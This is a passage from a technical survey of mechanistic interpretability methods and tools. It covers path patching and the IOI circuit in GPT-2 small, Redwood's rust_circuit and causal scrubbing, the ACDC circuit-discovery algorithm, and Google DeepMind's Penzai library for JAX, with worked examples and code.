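Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not how. If the researcher patches a head in layer 7, every later layer receives a changed residual stream. The head might affect the logits directly, or it might change where a head in layer 9 looks. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. They choose one sender head and a set of receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The method takes four forward passes:

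1. Run the three-name sentence and save the activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence and save the activations.
3. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output from the first pass. Hold every other head at its output from the second pass, but let the MLPs and LayerNorms recompute. Save what arrives at the receivers.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, replace only the receivers with the values saved in the third pass, let everything else run normally, and measure the logit difference.

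Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks any influence that travels through them, so only influence that travels directly along the residual stream or through MLPs reaches the receivers. In the fourth pass, the later heads are no longer frozen, so the logit difference shows how much this one connection affects the model's answer.

The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The first two passes can serve every sender, but the other two depend on which sender is under test, so testing all 144 heads against the logits takes about 290 passes per batch of sentences. This kind of search suits EasyTransformer, which keeps every head's output and its queries, keys and values separate, and can save them all in one pass. (In rust_circuit, Redwood later supported patching along chosen routes through arbitrary computational graphs.)

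### From the logits back to the names

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching every head's direct path to the logits at the last position. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) stood out for helping the model answer correctly. On average, these heads gave the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59.

To test whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the team took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team named them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower their logits, perhaps to keep the model from being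 too confident when it is wrong.

To find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the team patched the connections from other heads to the Name Movers' queries. Patching the connections from four heads in layers 7 and 8 made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team calls these four S-Inhibition Heads (S is the subject, "John"). They mostly attend to the second "John", and their output steers the Name Movers' attention away from "John".

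They send one signal for which name appears twice and another for where it first appears. The team separated the two signals by patching in outputs from sentences with different names or a different word order. Let p be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and let t be 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. The logit difference is then roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, so the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. The average error of this approximation is 7% of the normal logit difference.

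Another round of patching traced the position signal to heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the token just after the first "John", using information from heads that record the previous token at each position.

The complete circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record the preceding token at each position |
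| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" appeared earlier |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the copied name down |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the Name Movers are gone |

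The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues give 1.1%, but they count each head separately at every token position. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on one conference paper index gives 28 heads instead of 26.

The team was surprised that knocking out all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspect that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, led the model to compensate for missing parts, but they didn't test this. Such compensation is a problem for ablation in general, since a component can be important in normal use and still seem dispensable when removed.

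### Three tests of the circuit

A circuit is faithful if the model's average logit difference stays close to its original value when all heads outside the circuit are knocked out. The two averages differed by 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive 13-head version that left out the negative heads, the backup heads and three of the less clear-cut heads. The naive circuit was off by only 0.1. The measure also averages over sentences before comparing, so a circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others can still look accurate.

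The second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the model still agree when the same heads are removed from both. For a set of heads K inside the circuit, the team compared F(C without K) with F(M without K). If the model has spare heads that the circuit lacks, it will perform better than the circuit after the removal. When K was a random set or a whole class of heads, the two scores were close for the full circuit, and much closer than for the naive one. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. The naive circuit did about as badly under this search. The sets found by the search mix heads from several classes, so they give little indication of what the circuit is missing.

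The last test, minimality, checked whether every head is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to knock out first, so that removing that head would then have a visible effect. Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some barely reached that level. Knocking out backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 mattered only after the Name Movers and negative heads had been knocked out, and even then each lowered the score only from 0.45 to 0.41.

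None of the tests covers the MLPs, which ran normally throughout. But knocking out all the MLPs except the first layer's changes the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

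### Later verdicts on the circuit

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda praises this as "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model, a description that also shows how few such circuits there were.

One of the paper's authors later tested the circuit at Redwood with causal scrubbing, a more demanding method. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with a mean, wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. It also tests the proposed connections between heads, which the faithfulness test did not. When the MLPs were free to act along the circuit's routes, the average logit difference was 1.85, about half the original, and it varied widely from sentence to sentence. In a stricter version that allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, it was 0.83. The 26 heads account for much of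 the behaviour, but the diagram of how they work together is far less complete than one would expect from the 87%.

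## Rust_circuit: Redwood Research's models as computational graphs

A hook acts at one place in the model, but Redwood wanted to test hypotheses about routes between places. Such a test might require computing a head's query from the original sentence and its key from a different one, even though the head normally computes both from the same residual stream. Wang and colleagues could test a single connection with four forward passes and a set of frozen heads, but a hypothesis about a whole circuit covers many connections at once. Redwood therefore built rust_circuit, a library that represents the model as a computational graph and lets researchers run experiments by rewriting that graph.

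### Taking the model apart before it runs

A computational graph lists a model's operations in advance, whereas PyTorch carries them out as the forward pass reaches them. Each node is a function, such as a matrix multiplication or a sum, and each edge carries a value from one function to the next. A researcher can run the graph to get the model's output, or rearrange it first.

The same computation can have many graphs, some more detailed than others. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, describe several rewrites that leave the output unchanged on every input:

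- Split an attention layer into its heads, so that a hypothesis can single out some of them.
- Split a vector of tokens into slices, so that a hypothesis can single out some positions.
- Split an activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and a remainder.
- Split an activation into its mean over a dataset and its deviation from that mean.

After the first rewrite, one head's addition to the residual stream is an ordinary node, although Hugging Face's GPT-2 code never computes it.

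A reply to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post that introduced the method, gives a more general trick. Suppose a researcher believes that a simple function f captures the important part of an MLP's computation. For any f, the MLP's output equals f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x)), so the researcher can put this sum in the graph and replace only the second term, the error, with its value on another input. If the model still performs well, f captures the important part. Replacing the whole MLP with f would be a harsher test, because it would delete the error term and could give later layers values they never normally receive.

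EasyTransformer also rewrites the model, but its author decides once which activations to name. With a computational graph, the user can divide the model differently for each hypothesis. Redwood Research requires only that the rewritten graph produce the same output as the original on every input in the dataset.

### The public record of the library

Redwood Research published the code with hardly any explanation. Its GitHub page lists a repository named `rust_circuit_public` and a fork of maturin, a tool that packages Rust code for use from Python, so users presumably write their experiments in Python while compiled Rust code handles the graph. The package index PyPI offers version 0.4.5 as source code and as prebuilt files for Linux. Neither that version's page nor the page for an earlier version, 0.2.64, has a description. The source download grew from 124 KB to 604 KB between the two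 versions, so this was more than a quick prototype.

Redwood's research write-ups explain the ideas but don't list the library's node types or the commands for finding nodes and evaluating a graph. They credit Tao Lin with writing the software for the causal scrubbing research. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released an open-source framework for their experiments, but their paper doesn't name it. The framework was probably rust_circuit or something built on it.

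The library's largest group of outside users probably came from REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Participants tried to explain behaviours of small transformers and tested their explanations with causal scrubbing. Redwood told them that its library for manipulating computational graphs would let them run experiments that would be "quite error-prone and painful with other tools", though it offered no comparison. The organisers also hoped that a shared test would make many participants' work easier to review, since earlier research had no agreed standard of evidence. They released the programme's code as `remix_public`, and a commenter on the causal scrubbing post recommended the REMIX material for learning the library.

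### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths through any computational graph. The researcher divides all the paths from input to output into important ones, which receive a reference input, x_r, and unimportant ones, which receive a counterfactual input, x_c. If the division is right, the output should stay close to what the model produces from the reference input alone.

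Their running example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and connections that skip past each of them. With simple functions for the layers, it's possible to do the whole experiment by hand:

```
f0(x) = 2x
A(x)  = f0(x) + x
f1(a) = a²
G(x)  = f1(A(x)) + A(x)
```

Here A corresponds to the residual stream after the first layer. For a reference input of 1, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

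To test the claim that f1 doesn't matter, we can replace f1's output with its value on a counterfactual input of 2. A(2) is 6, so f1 gives 36. The skip connection still carries the reference value 3, so the total is 39, which shows that the claim is badly wrong.

A narrower claim might be that f1 matters but doesn't use what f0 adds to the stream. In a transformer, this happens when an earlier layer writes to one part of the residual stream and a later layer reads from another. The original graph provides no way to test this claim, because f0's output goes into A, which feeds both f1 and the final sum. Changing f0 therefore changes both f1's input and the sum.

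Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this with an operation they call Treeify. Wherever several later nodes use the same result, Treeify copies everything upstream of that result, so that each user has a private copy. Here it first copies A, one copy for f1 and one for the final sum. Each copy of A uses the input twice, once through f0 and once directly, so Treeify copies the input as well. The finished tree has four inputs, one for each path:

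```
G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0
```

If all four inputs are the same, this gives the same answer as G. To patch only the path through f0 into f1, set x3 to 2 and leave the others at 1. The result is f1(4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 28. Other choices give:

| Paths that receive the counterfactual | Output | Change from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| The skip connection into f1 (x2) | 19 | 7 |
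| The path through f0 into f1 (x3) | 28 | 16 |
| Both paths into f1 (x2 and x3) | 39 | 27 |
| All four | 42 | 30 |

The separate effects of x2 and x3 are 7 and 16, which add up to 23, but patching both changes the output by 27. The difference arises because f1 squares its input. A researcher therefore can't test paths one at a time and add up the results.

All unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose a layer has learned to erase x from the residual stream, so that f0(x) = −x and the output f0(x) + x is always 0. Patching only one path with 2 instead of 1 changes the output to −1 or 1, depending on the path. Patching both with 2 leaves it at 0, which is sensible because the paths together do nothing. If one path received 2 and the other 5, the output would be 3 or −3, which the network never produces.

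### Scoring a hypothesis

A complete hypothesis specifies the graph, the important paths, the pairs of reference and counterfactual inputs, and a measure δ of how much two outputs differ. δ can be the absolute difference if the outputs are single numbers, or the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) if they are next-token probabilities.

Write G_H(x_r, x_c) for the output when the important paths receive x_r and the rest receive x_c. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is the average change caused by patching the unimportant paths. The average total effect (ATE) is the change from replacing the whole input:

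```
AUE = average of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))
ATE = average of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))
proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE
```

With 1 and 2 as the only pair of inputs in the example, the ATE is 30. The hypothesis that only the path through f0 into f1 is unimportant has an AUE of 16 and explains 47% of the ATE. The hypothesis that f1 doesn't matter at all explains 10%. A hypothesis scores below zero if patching the supposedly unimportant paths changes the output more than replacing everything does.

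If the model is usually right and very confident, a random counterfactual raises its loss enormously. This makes the denominator so large that even a poor hypothesis can explain nearly 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing the hypothesis with a uniform guess in such cases.

### What induction heads use

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high confidence. The minimal explanation, which goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, involves two kinds of head from the IOI circuit. A previous-token head marks the first "athan" as following "N", and an induction head at the second "N" uses that mark to find the token and copy it.

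The team wanted to know how much of the heads' behaviour this explains. They studied a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Judging by its attention patterns, head 0.0 appeared to be the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 appeared to be induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web pages from OpenWebText, which the model hadn't seen in training. The graph included the loss on each token, so the hypotheses had to explain only the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

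As a baseline, the team gave a random text to every path through the two induction heads. This changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. A score of 0% therefore means that a hypothesis does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means that it reproduces the original loss on every token. They started from the minimal explanation and added paths in three rounds:

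| Hypothesis | What the induction heads may use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The current token, the token to copy, and the previous-token head's output | 28.2% |
| Positional | Also these tokens' information by way of any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | Also the tokens just before, in a window of three | 55.2% |
| Final | Also, for head 1.5's keys, the token to copy itself | 73.5% |

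The initial hypothesis did poorly on all three of a head's inputs. It explained 64.1% when the team restricted only the values to the paths it allowed, 48.7% when they restricted only the queries, and 53.3% when they restricted only the keys.

The first refinement came from the first-layer attention patterns. Several of those heads attend partly to their own position, so they put a transformed copy of the current token into the residual stream. The induction heads could have learned to read this copy as well as the original. Allowing it raised the score for values to 86.2% and for queries to 72.6%, but the keys hardly improved. (For the keys, the team also removed tokens before the immediately preceding one, to keep the hypothesis small.)

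The weak result for the keys suggested that the removed tokens mattered. One first-layer head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens instead of just one, so the induction heads might attend more to places where the last two or three tokens match. The team restored the nearby tokens to both queries and keys, and found that three tokens was the shortest window that worked well.

To find what was still missing, they looked at individual texts and coloured each token by how much the patching changed its loss. An article about a musician mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model expected "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction and so did better on "Jazz". But it also did worse on repeated words such as "Newport", which induction doesn't explain.

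Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting. Once a token has appeared, the head raises the predicted probability that it will appear again, whatever came before it. Parroting requires the head's keys to depend on the token it might copy, which the earlier hypotheses had ruled out. Allowing that dependence produced the largest gain since the first round.

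Adding paths generally raises the score, and a hypothesis that includes every path gets 100% by definition. The result is still informative because the team added a modest number of paths and had a reason for each. It shows that the minimal explanation misses most of what these two heads do in ordinary text, and even the final version leaves about a quarter unexplained.

### The choice of counterfactual

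The answer also depends on which inputs the researcher swaps. In the same paper, the team gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N ranging from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. The team wanted to find the attention heads that use the particular value of N.

They compared path patching, using a different number as the counterfactual, with adding random noise to the representation of the number in the prompt. The probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% with noise in the input to head 5.6, and to 83.9% with noise in the input to head 6.1. Patching in a different number left it at about 88% for both heads. These heads probably help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, but not which number, so patching in another number preserves the information they use,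 while noise destroys it.

Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, explained 72.8% of the behaviour, and eight of the model's 144 heads explained 98%. The team built these sets automatically by adding heads in order of their individual effects. They ran similar experiments on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Causal scrubbing tests the meaning too

Path patching tests where information travels. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood published earlier, also tests what the information represents. A causal scrubbing hypothesis consists of a graph of the model, a smaller graph that a person can understand, and a correspondence between their nodes.

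Redwood Research gives an example with inputs of three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A in the model represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B represents the same for the second number, and node D represents whether at least one of these is true. The third number and a further node, C, don't matter. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, then:

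- A's activation from one input can replace its activation from the other, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- B's activations can't be exchanged, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
- D's activations can be exchanged, because at least one condition holds for each input.
- C can take its activation from any input at all.

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It starts at the output and works backwards. For each important node, it picks a random input on which the corresponding node in the human-readable graph has the right value, then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. Unimportant nodes get an unrestricted random input. The final activation can combine pieces from dozens of inputs. The researcher then checks whether the average loss is still close to the original.

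Path patching is the special case that makes no claims about meaning. Important paths keep the exact reference input, so the software needs only two inputs per test and can reuse many intermediate results.

Redwood replaces activations with real ones from other inputs because a mean, like a zero, can be a value that the model never produces.

The team tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They had already worked out an explanation in which two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks the nesting. They specified how these checks work in two further claims, one for the first two heads and one for the third. Adding either claim to the basic explanation preserved 88% or 84% of the model's performance, and adding both preserved 72%. The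 more detail the explanation contained, the more replacements it permitted, and the more its mistakes showed. (The complete version combined up to 51 inputs in one run.)

Redwood also tested explanations of induction on tokens where it was likely to help. A simple explanation recovered 35% of the performance, and a refined one recovered 86%. These numbers aren't comparable with those from path patching, because the data were different and because causal scrubbing compares average losses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

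### High scores for incomplete explanations

Errors on different examples can also cancel in the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit. The AUE avoids this by measuring the difference on each example before averaging. Sometimes, though, researchers want this cancellation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a dataset of questions about which of two animals is bigger. A model may favour common words regardless of size, but if the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, that preference helps as often as it hurts and disappears from the average, leaving the behaviour that concerns the animals.

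A hypothesis can also have a low AUE while leaving out relevant components, because the AUE only measures whether the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested data. If five identical components vote on an answer and the majority wins, any three are sufficient, so a hypothesis that names only three has an AUE of zero even though it omits two that do the same work. GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when the Name Movers are removed, suggest that real models contain similar redundancy.

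Causal scrubbing can also miss components that work against the behaviour. The IOI circuit has negative heads that make the correct name less likely. An explanation that leaves them out can score well because scrambling them helps the model on these sentences. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If every long sentence in the data is a question and every question is long, a length detector and a question detector permit the same replacements.

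*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. In earlier experiments, Geiger changed a node that the hypothesis treats as important, predicted from its supposed meaning how the output should change, and checked the prediction. This test complements Redwood's two methods, which mostly check that the output stays the same.

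The amount of computation is a further problem. The example network has two layers and four paths, and each additional layer with a skip connection doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so it has 2^24 paths, or about 17 million. If the graph separates the heads, there are 13 ways past each attention layer (through one of the 12 heads or around them all) and two ways past each MLP, for a total of about 95 quadrillion paths.

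Redwood's software doesn't need to build that tree in full. Path patching uses the same two inputs everywhere, so the software can compute a repeated piece such as f0(x_c) once and store it. Causal scrubbing allows less reuse because it keeps drawing new inputs. Replying to a question under the post, one commenter confirms that the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, and says Redwood had made several attempts to fix this.

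### Redwood leaves interpretability, and ACDC leaves Redwood's tools

A few months after the causal scrubbing post, one of Redwood's researchers commented under it that he didn't really know what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have made him sympathetic to an explanation, but with much lower scores he couldn't tell whether the explanation was nearly good enough or useless. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, describes the method's main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He says these results led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later, and that he is glad it did.

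Shlegeris also says that few others adopted causal scrubbing because it's somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to use it. Another commenter disagrees about its influence and lists several uses on small models. In one, he used his own implementation to check an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up well. One reply to a reader who asked for code also recommends writing your own implementation, warning that "our software is probably more of a pain than it's worth".

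There is little sign that Redwood still maintains rust_circuit. The prebuilt files for version 0.4.5 cover Python 3.9 to 3.11 but not 3.12, which came out in October 2023. Someone could still compile the source for a newer version of Python, but the package has no description to help them.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a program that searches for circuits, is the clearest example of a move away from the library. Arthur Conmy, an author of the IOI paper, began it at Redwood. In an early note, *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, he says that he and his collaborators are developing the method with Redwood's in-house tools. He warns that the public prototype isn't maintained and advises readers to wait for Redwood to release its software.

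Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present the finished algorithm. It automates the slowest part of the IOI research, the long series of patching experiments:

1. Start with the full graph, a set of prompts for the task, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold.
2. Visit the nodes in order from output to input.
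3. For each edge that enters a node, replace the value on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than the threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. On other tasks, its results varied with the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case with the order in which it visited the edges. Conmy's early note describes another failure. If five heads each add 1 to an output and the threshold is 2, the search discards all five, even though together they produce the whole effect.

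*Automatic Circuit Discovery* is also research on computational graphs, but its published code doesn't use Redwood's library. According to its GitHub page, the code builds on the `HookPoint` and `HookedTransformer` classes from TransformerLens. To patch a single edge, the program has to change what one component receives without affecting the others, and the project's to-do list mentions adding a hook point to TransformerLens at the input of each MLP.

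None of these documents explains the switch. One plausible reason is that TransformerLens was already public and many researchers knew it, whereas Conmy had been waiting for Redwood to release its tools. His paper also lists him as independent and notes that part of the work took place at Redwood.

Later tools for testing circuits followed the same route. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) introduces AutoCircuit, a library that supports TransformerLens models and, in a test on a tiny model, ran the ACDC algorithm much faster than the original code. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) comes with circuitry, a package that wraps TransformerLens and hides the hooks. The user specifies a circuit as a set of nodes and edges, and the package can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU. One of its tests checks whether a circuit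 performs at least as well as the full model on at least half the inputs. The IOI circuit did better than the model on only 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits from naturally trained models did so on at most 10%.

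## Penzai: Google DeepMind's JAX models as editable data

Hooks suit PyTorch, but they work badly in JAX, the numerical library behind much of Google's machine learning research. Daniel Johnson, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, wrote Penzai to give JAX users another way to read and change activations, and described it in 2024. A Penzai model is a Python object that contains every step of the forward pass as a separate part. Changing the object changes the computation, much as rewriting the graph does in rust_circuit. (The name is that of a Chinese art of growing miniature trees, according to the home page of Penzai.)

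### Why hooks fit JAX badly

JAX has no built-in support for defining neural networks, as Google Cloud points out in a guide for PyTorch users. It provides fast array arithmetic and tools that turn one function into another. If `f` computes a model's loss, `jax.grad(f)` computes the gradient of that loss. `jax.vmap(f)` applies `f` to a batch of inputs, and `jax.jit(f)` is a compiled version of `f` that runs faster.

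These tools are meant for pure functions, whose output depends only on their inputs and which have no other effect when run. Hooks break both rules, because the list of active hooks affects the output without being an input, and a typical hook stores an activation outside the function.

The trouble is easiest to see with compilation. JAX first runs the Python code once with placeholders, called tracers, instead of numbers. It records the operations and compiles the record. For later inputs of the same shape and type, it runs the compiled program and skips the Python code. Suppose a researcher tries to save an activation, `h`, in a list:

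```
saved = []

@jax.jit
def f(x):
    h = 2 * x
    saved.append(h)
    return h + 1
```

`f(3.0)` correctly returns 7, but the list now contains a tracer where the researcher expected 6. `f(4.0)` returns 9 and adds nothing to the list, because JAX no longer runs the line that appends to it. Hooks that change activations fail in a similar way. A hook added after compilation never runs, and one removed later stays in the compiled program. Johnson says this clash between global state and pure functions made interpretability work harder in JAX than in other frameworks.

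### A model as a tree of steps

JAX's tools accept complicated inputs as long as they are pytrees, which are nested data structures whose leaves, usually arrays, JAX can traverse and transform. For example, a dictionary with a weight matrix and a bias vector is a pytree with two leaves, and `jax.grad` can return its gradient as a dictionary with the same two keys.

Penzai's layers are also pytrees. *How to Think in Penzai* (2024), the library's design guide, describes each layer as a frozen dataclass, a Python object with a fixed set of fields that can't be reassigned after it is created. Large layers contain smaller ones, so the model is a tree. Equinox, an earlier JAX library, represents models the same way. Johnson's main idea was to put the forward pass into the tree as well.

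Combinators make this possible. A combinator is a layer that organises other layers and leaves the arithmetic to them. `Sequential` runs its children in order and passes each one's output to the next. `Attention` has five children and no weights of its own. It does the following:

```
query  = input_to_query(x)
key    = input_to_key(x)
value  = input_to_value(x)
attn   = query_key_to_attn((query, key))
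output = attn_value_to_output((attn, value))
```

The child layers do everything else, including the dot products, the mask and the softmax, so the same `Attention` combinator works for models that handle token positions differently and for models in which several heads share keys and values.

In Penzai, attention scores pass directly from the mask layer to the softmax layer inside `query_key_to_attn`, so a user can insert a new layer between the two. In Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, the scores are a local variable that no hook can reach.

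Most model code also contains conditional statements that choose what to do during the forward pass. TransformerLens has many because a single class has to cover every supported model. Penzai's models avoid them because the code that builds a model reads the configuration, creates only the layers it needs, and then discards most of the settings. An `MLP` object, for instance, behaves exactly like a plain `Sequential` with the same children, because the `MLP` class adds no behavior after building them.

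Penzai uses different layers for different modes of running a model. When a transformer generates text one token at a time, it can save the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. A Penzai user turns this on by replacing every `Attention` with a `KVCachingAttention`, which keeps the same children. Any layers the user has inserted into those children remain in place, so they can change activations while the model generates text quickly.

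Every layer takes one main input, usually the output of the layer before it. Side inputs carry other information, such as the attention mask or token positions. They are keyword arguments that combinators pass to all their children, and layers ignore any they don't use. Because all layers follow this convention, a user can put a new layer between two existing ones without editing either.

### A softmax with named axes

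Array code usually refers to an array's dimensions by position. GPT-2 small's attention scores for five tokens form a 12 by 5 by 5 array, with one 5 by 5 table per head. The softmax has to run along the key dimension. If a researcher picks the query dimension by mistake, the result has the same shape and the program gives no error.

Penzai gives dimensions names, so the same array has named axes `heads`, `query` and `key`. It doesn't need a special softmax that understands names. The user temporarily turns one named axis back into an ordinary position, applies JAX's own softmax, and restores the name:

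```
pattern = pz.nx.nmap(jax.nn.softmax)(
    scores.untag("key"), axis=0
).tag("key")
```

Penzai tracks positional and named axes separately. Penzai's *Named Axes in Penzai* (2024) prints both shapes after each step of its examples. For the attention scores they are:

| Step | Positional shape | Named shape |
|---|---|---|
| Start with `scores` | | heads 12, query 5, key 5 |
| `untag("key")` | (5,) | heads 12, query 5 |
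| Apply softmax through `nmap` | (5,) | heads 12, query 5 |
| `tag("key")` | | heads 12, query 5, key 5 |

`nmap` takes an ordinary JAX function and repeats it over all named axes, using `jax.vmap` internally. The softmax therefore receives a vector of five numbers for each of the 60 combinations of head and query. If the researcher runs eight texts at once and adds an axis named `batch`, the same code handles 480 vectors.

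When a function takes more than one array, `nmap` matches axes by name. Suppose the queries have axes `query`, `heads` and `embed`, and the keys have axes `key`, `heads` and `embed`, where `embed` holds each head's 64 numbers. Untagging `embed` in both arrays and applying JAX's dot product gives the 12 by 5 by 5 scores, before the division by 8. The two token axes need different names. If both were named `token`, `nmap` would pair each token's query only with its own key and return 60 scores instead of 300.

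Named axes don't prevent every mistake. The tutorial's attention example, which has 10 tokens and 16 numbers per head, divides the scores by the square root of 10 instead of the usual square root of 16.

Haliax, another JAX library with named tensors, partly inspired Penzai's named-tensor system. Haliax attaches a size to each axis name and supplies its own named version of each function, whereas Penzai can lift any JAX function with `nmap`.

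### Two edits with pz.select

Users change a model with `pz.select`, a tool that finds parts of a pytree by type or position and returns a modified copy. This code inserts a layer after every attention softmax:

```
blocks = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
softmaxes = blocks.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
patched = softmaxes.insert_after(new_layer)
```

The first search finds the attention blocks, and the next one finds the softmax layers inside them. `insert_after` puts the new layer right after the softmax in a `Sequential`, so it receives the attention pattern and its output replaces the pattern. A layer that returns its input unchanged can print or save the pattern, and one that returns something else changes what the heads do. Adding `.pick_nth_selected(1)` after the first search limits the edit to the block with index 1.

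The other edit replaces layers instead of adding them. LoRA is a method for fine-tuning a model cheaply. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices, so that a linear layer computes x(W + AB) instead of xW. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a correction of rank 8, A is 768 by 8 and B is 8 by 768. Training changes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. If `loraify` is a function that turns an ordinary linear layer into one with such a correction, the edit is:

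```
tuned = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Linear)
    .apply(loraify)
)
```

Neither edit changes `model`. The copy reuses the unchanged parts, including the weights in the accelerator's memory, so a researcher can keep several versions of a large model with little extra memory. A model with hooks behaves differently depending on which hooks are active. A researcher using Penzai can still run the wrong version by accident, but printing that version shows every change to it.

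### From data effects to variables

A layer in an immutable model can't save an activation by changing its own fields, so the activation has to be stored elsewhere. Some models also use the same weights in two places, and training has to keep them identical. A pytree of plain arrays can't express that two leaves are the same parameter.

Penzai's original V1 design handled these cases with a system of data effects. To save an activation, the user inserted a layer with a marker indicating that it needed storage. An outer layer, the handler, replaced the marker with a reference to itself. During the forward pass, the handler made a temporary copy of the model and swapped the reference for a mutable Python object. It then collected the saved values and discarded the copy.

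This kept models immutable between runs, but Penzai's *Changes in the V2 API* lists several drawbacks. Anyone who used a model with shared weights had to learn about handlers. The shared weights were stored in the handler instead of in the layers that used them, so they were hard to find in a printout. To edit such a model, users had to disconnect the handlers and reconnect them afterwards. They also couldn't compile a single block inside a model, because the block might depend on a handler further out.

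V2 allows two kinds of mutable object as leaves of the tree. A `Parameter` holds weights that training updates, and a `StateVariable` holds values that can change during a forward pass. The layers around them are still immutable. To share weights, the model contains the same `Parameter` object twice. Saving an activation takes a short layer:

```
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class SaveIntermediate(pz.nn.Layer):
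    saved: pz.StateVariable

    def __call__(self, value, **side_inputs):
        self.saved.value = value
        return value
```

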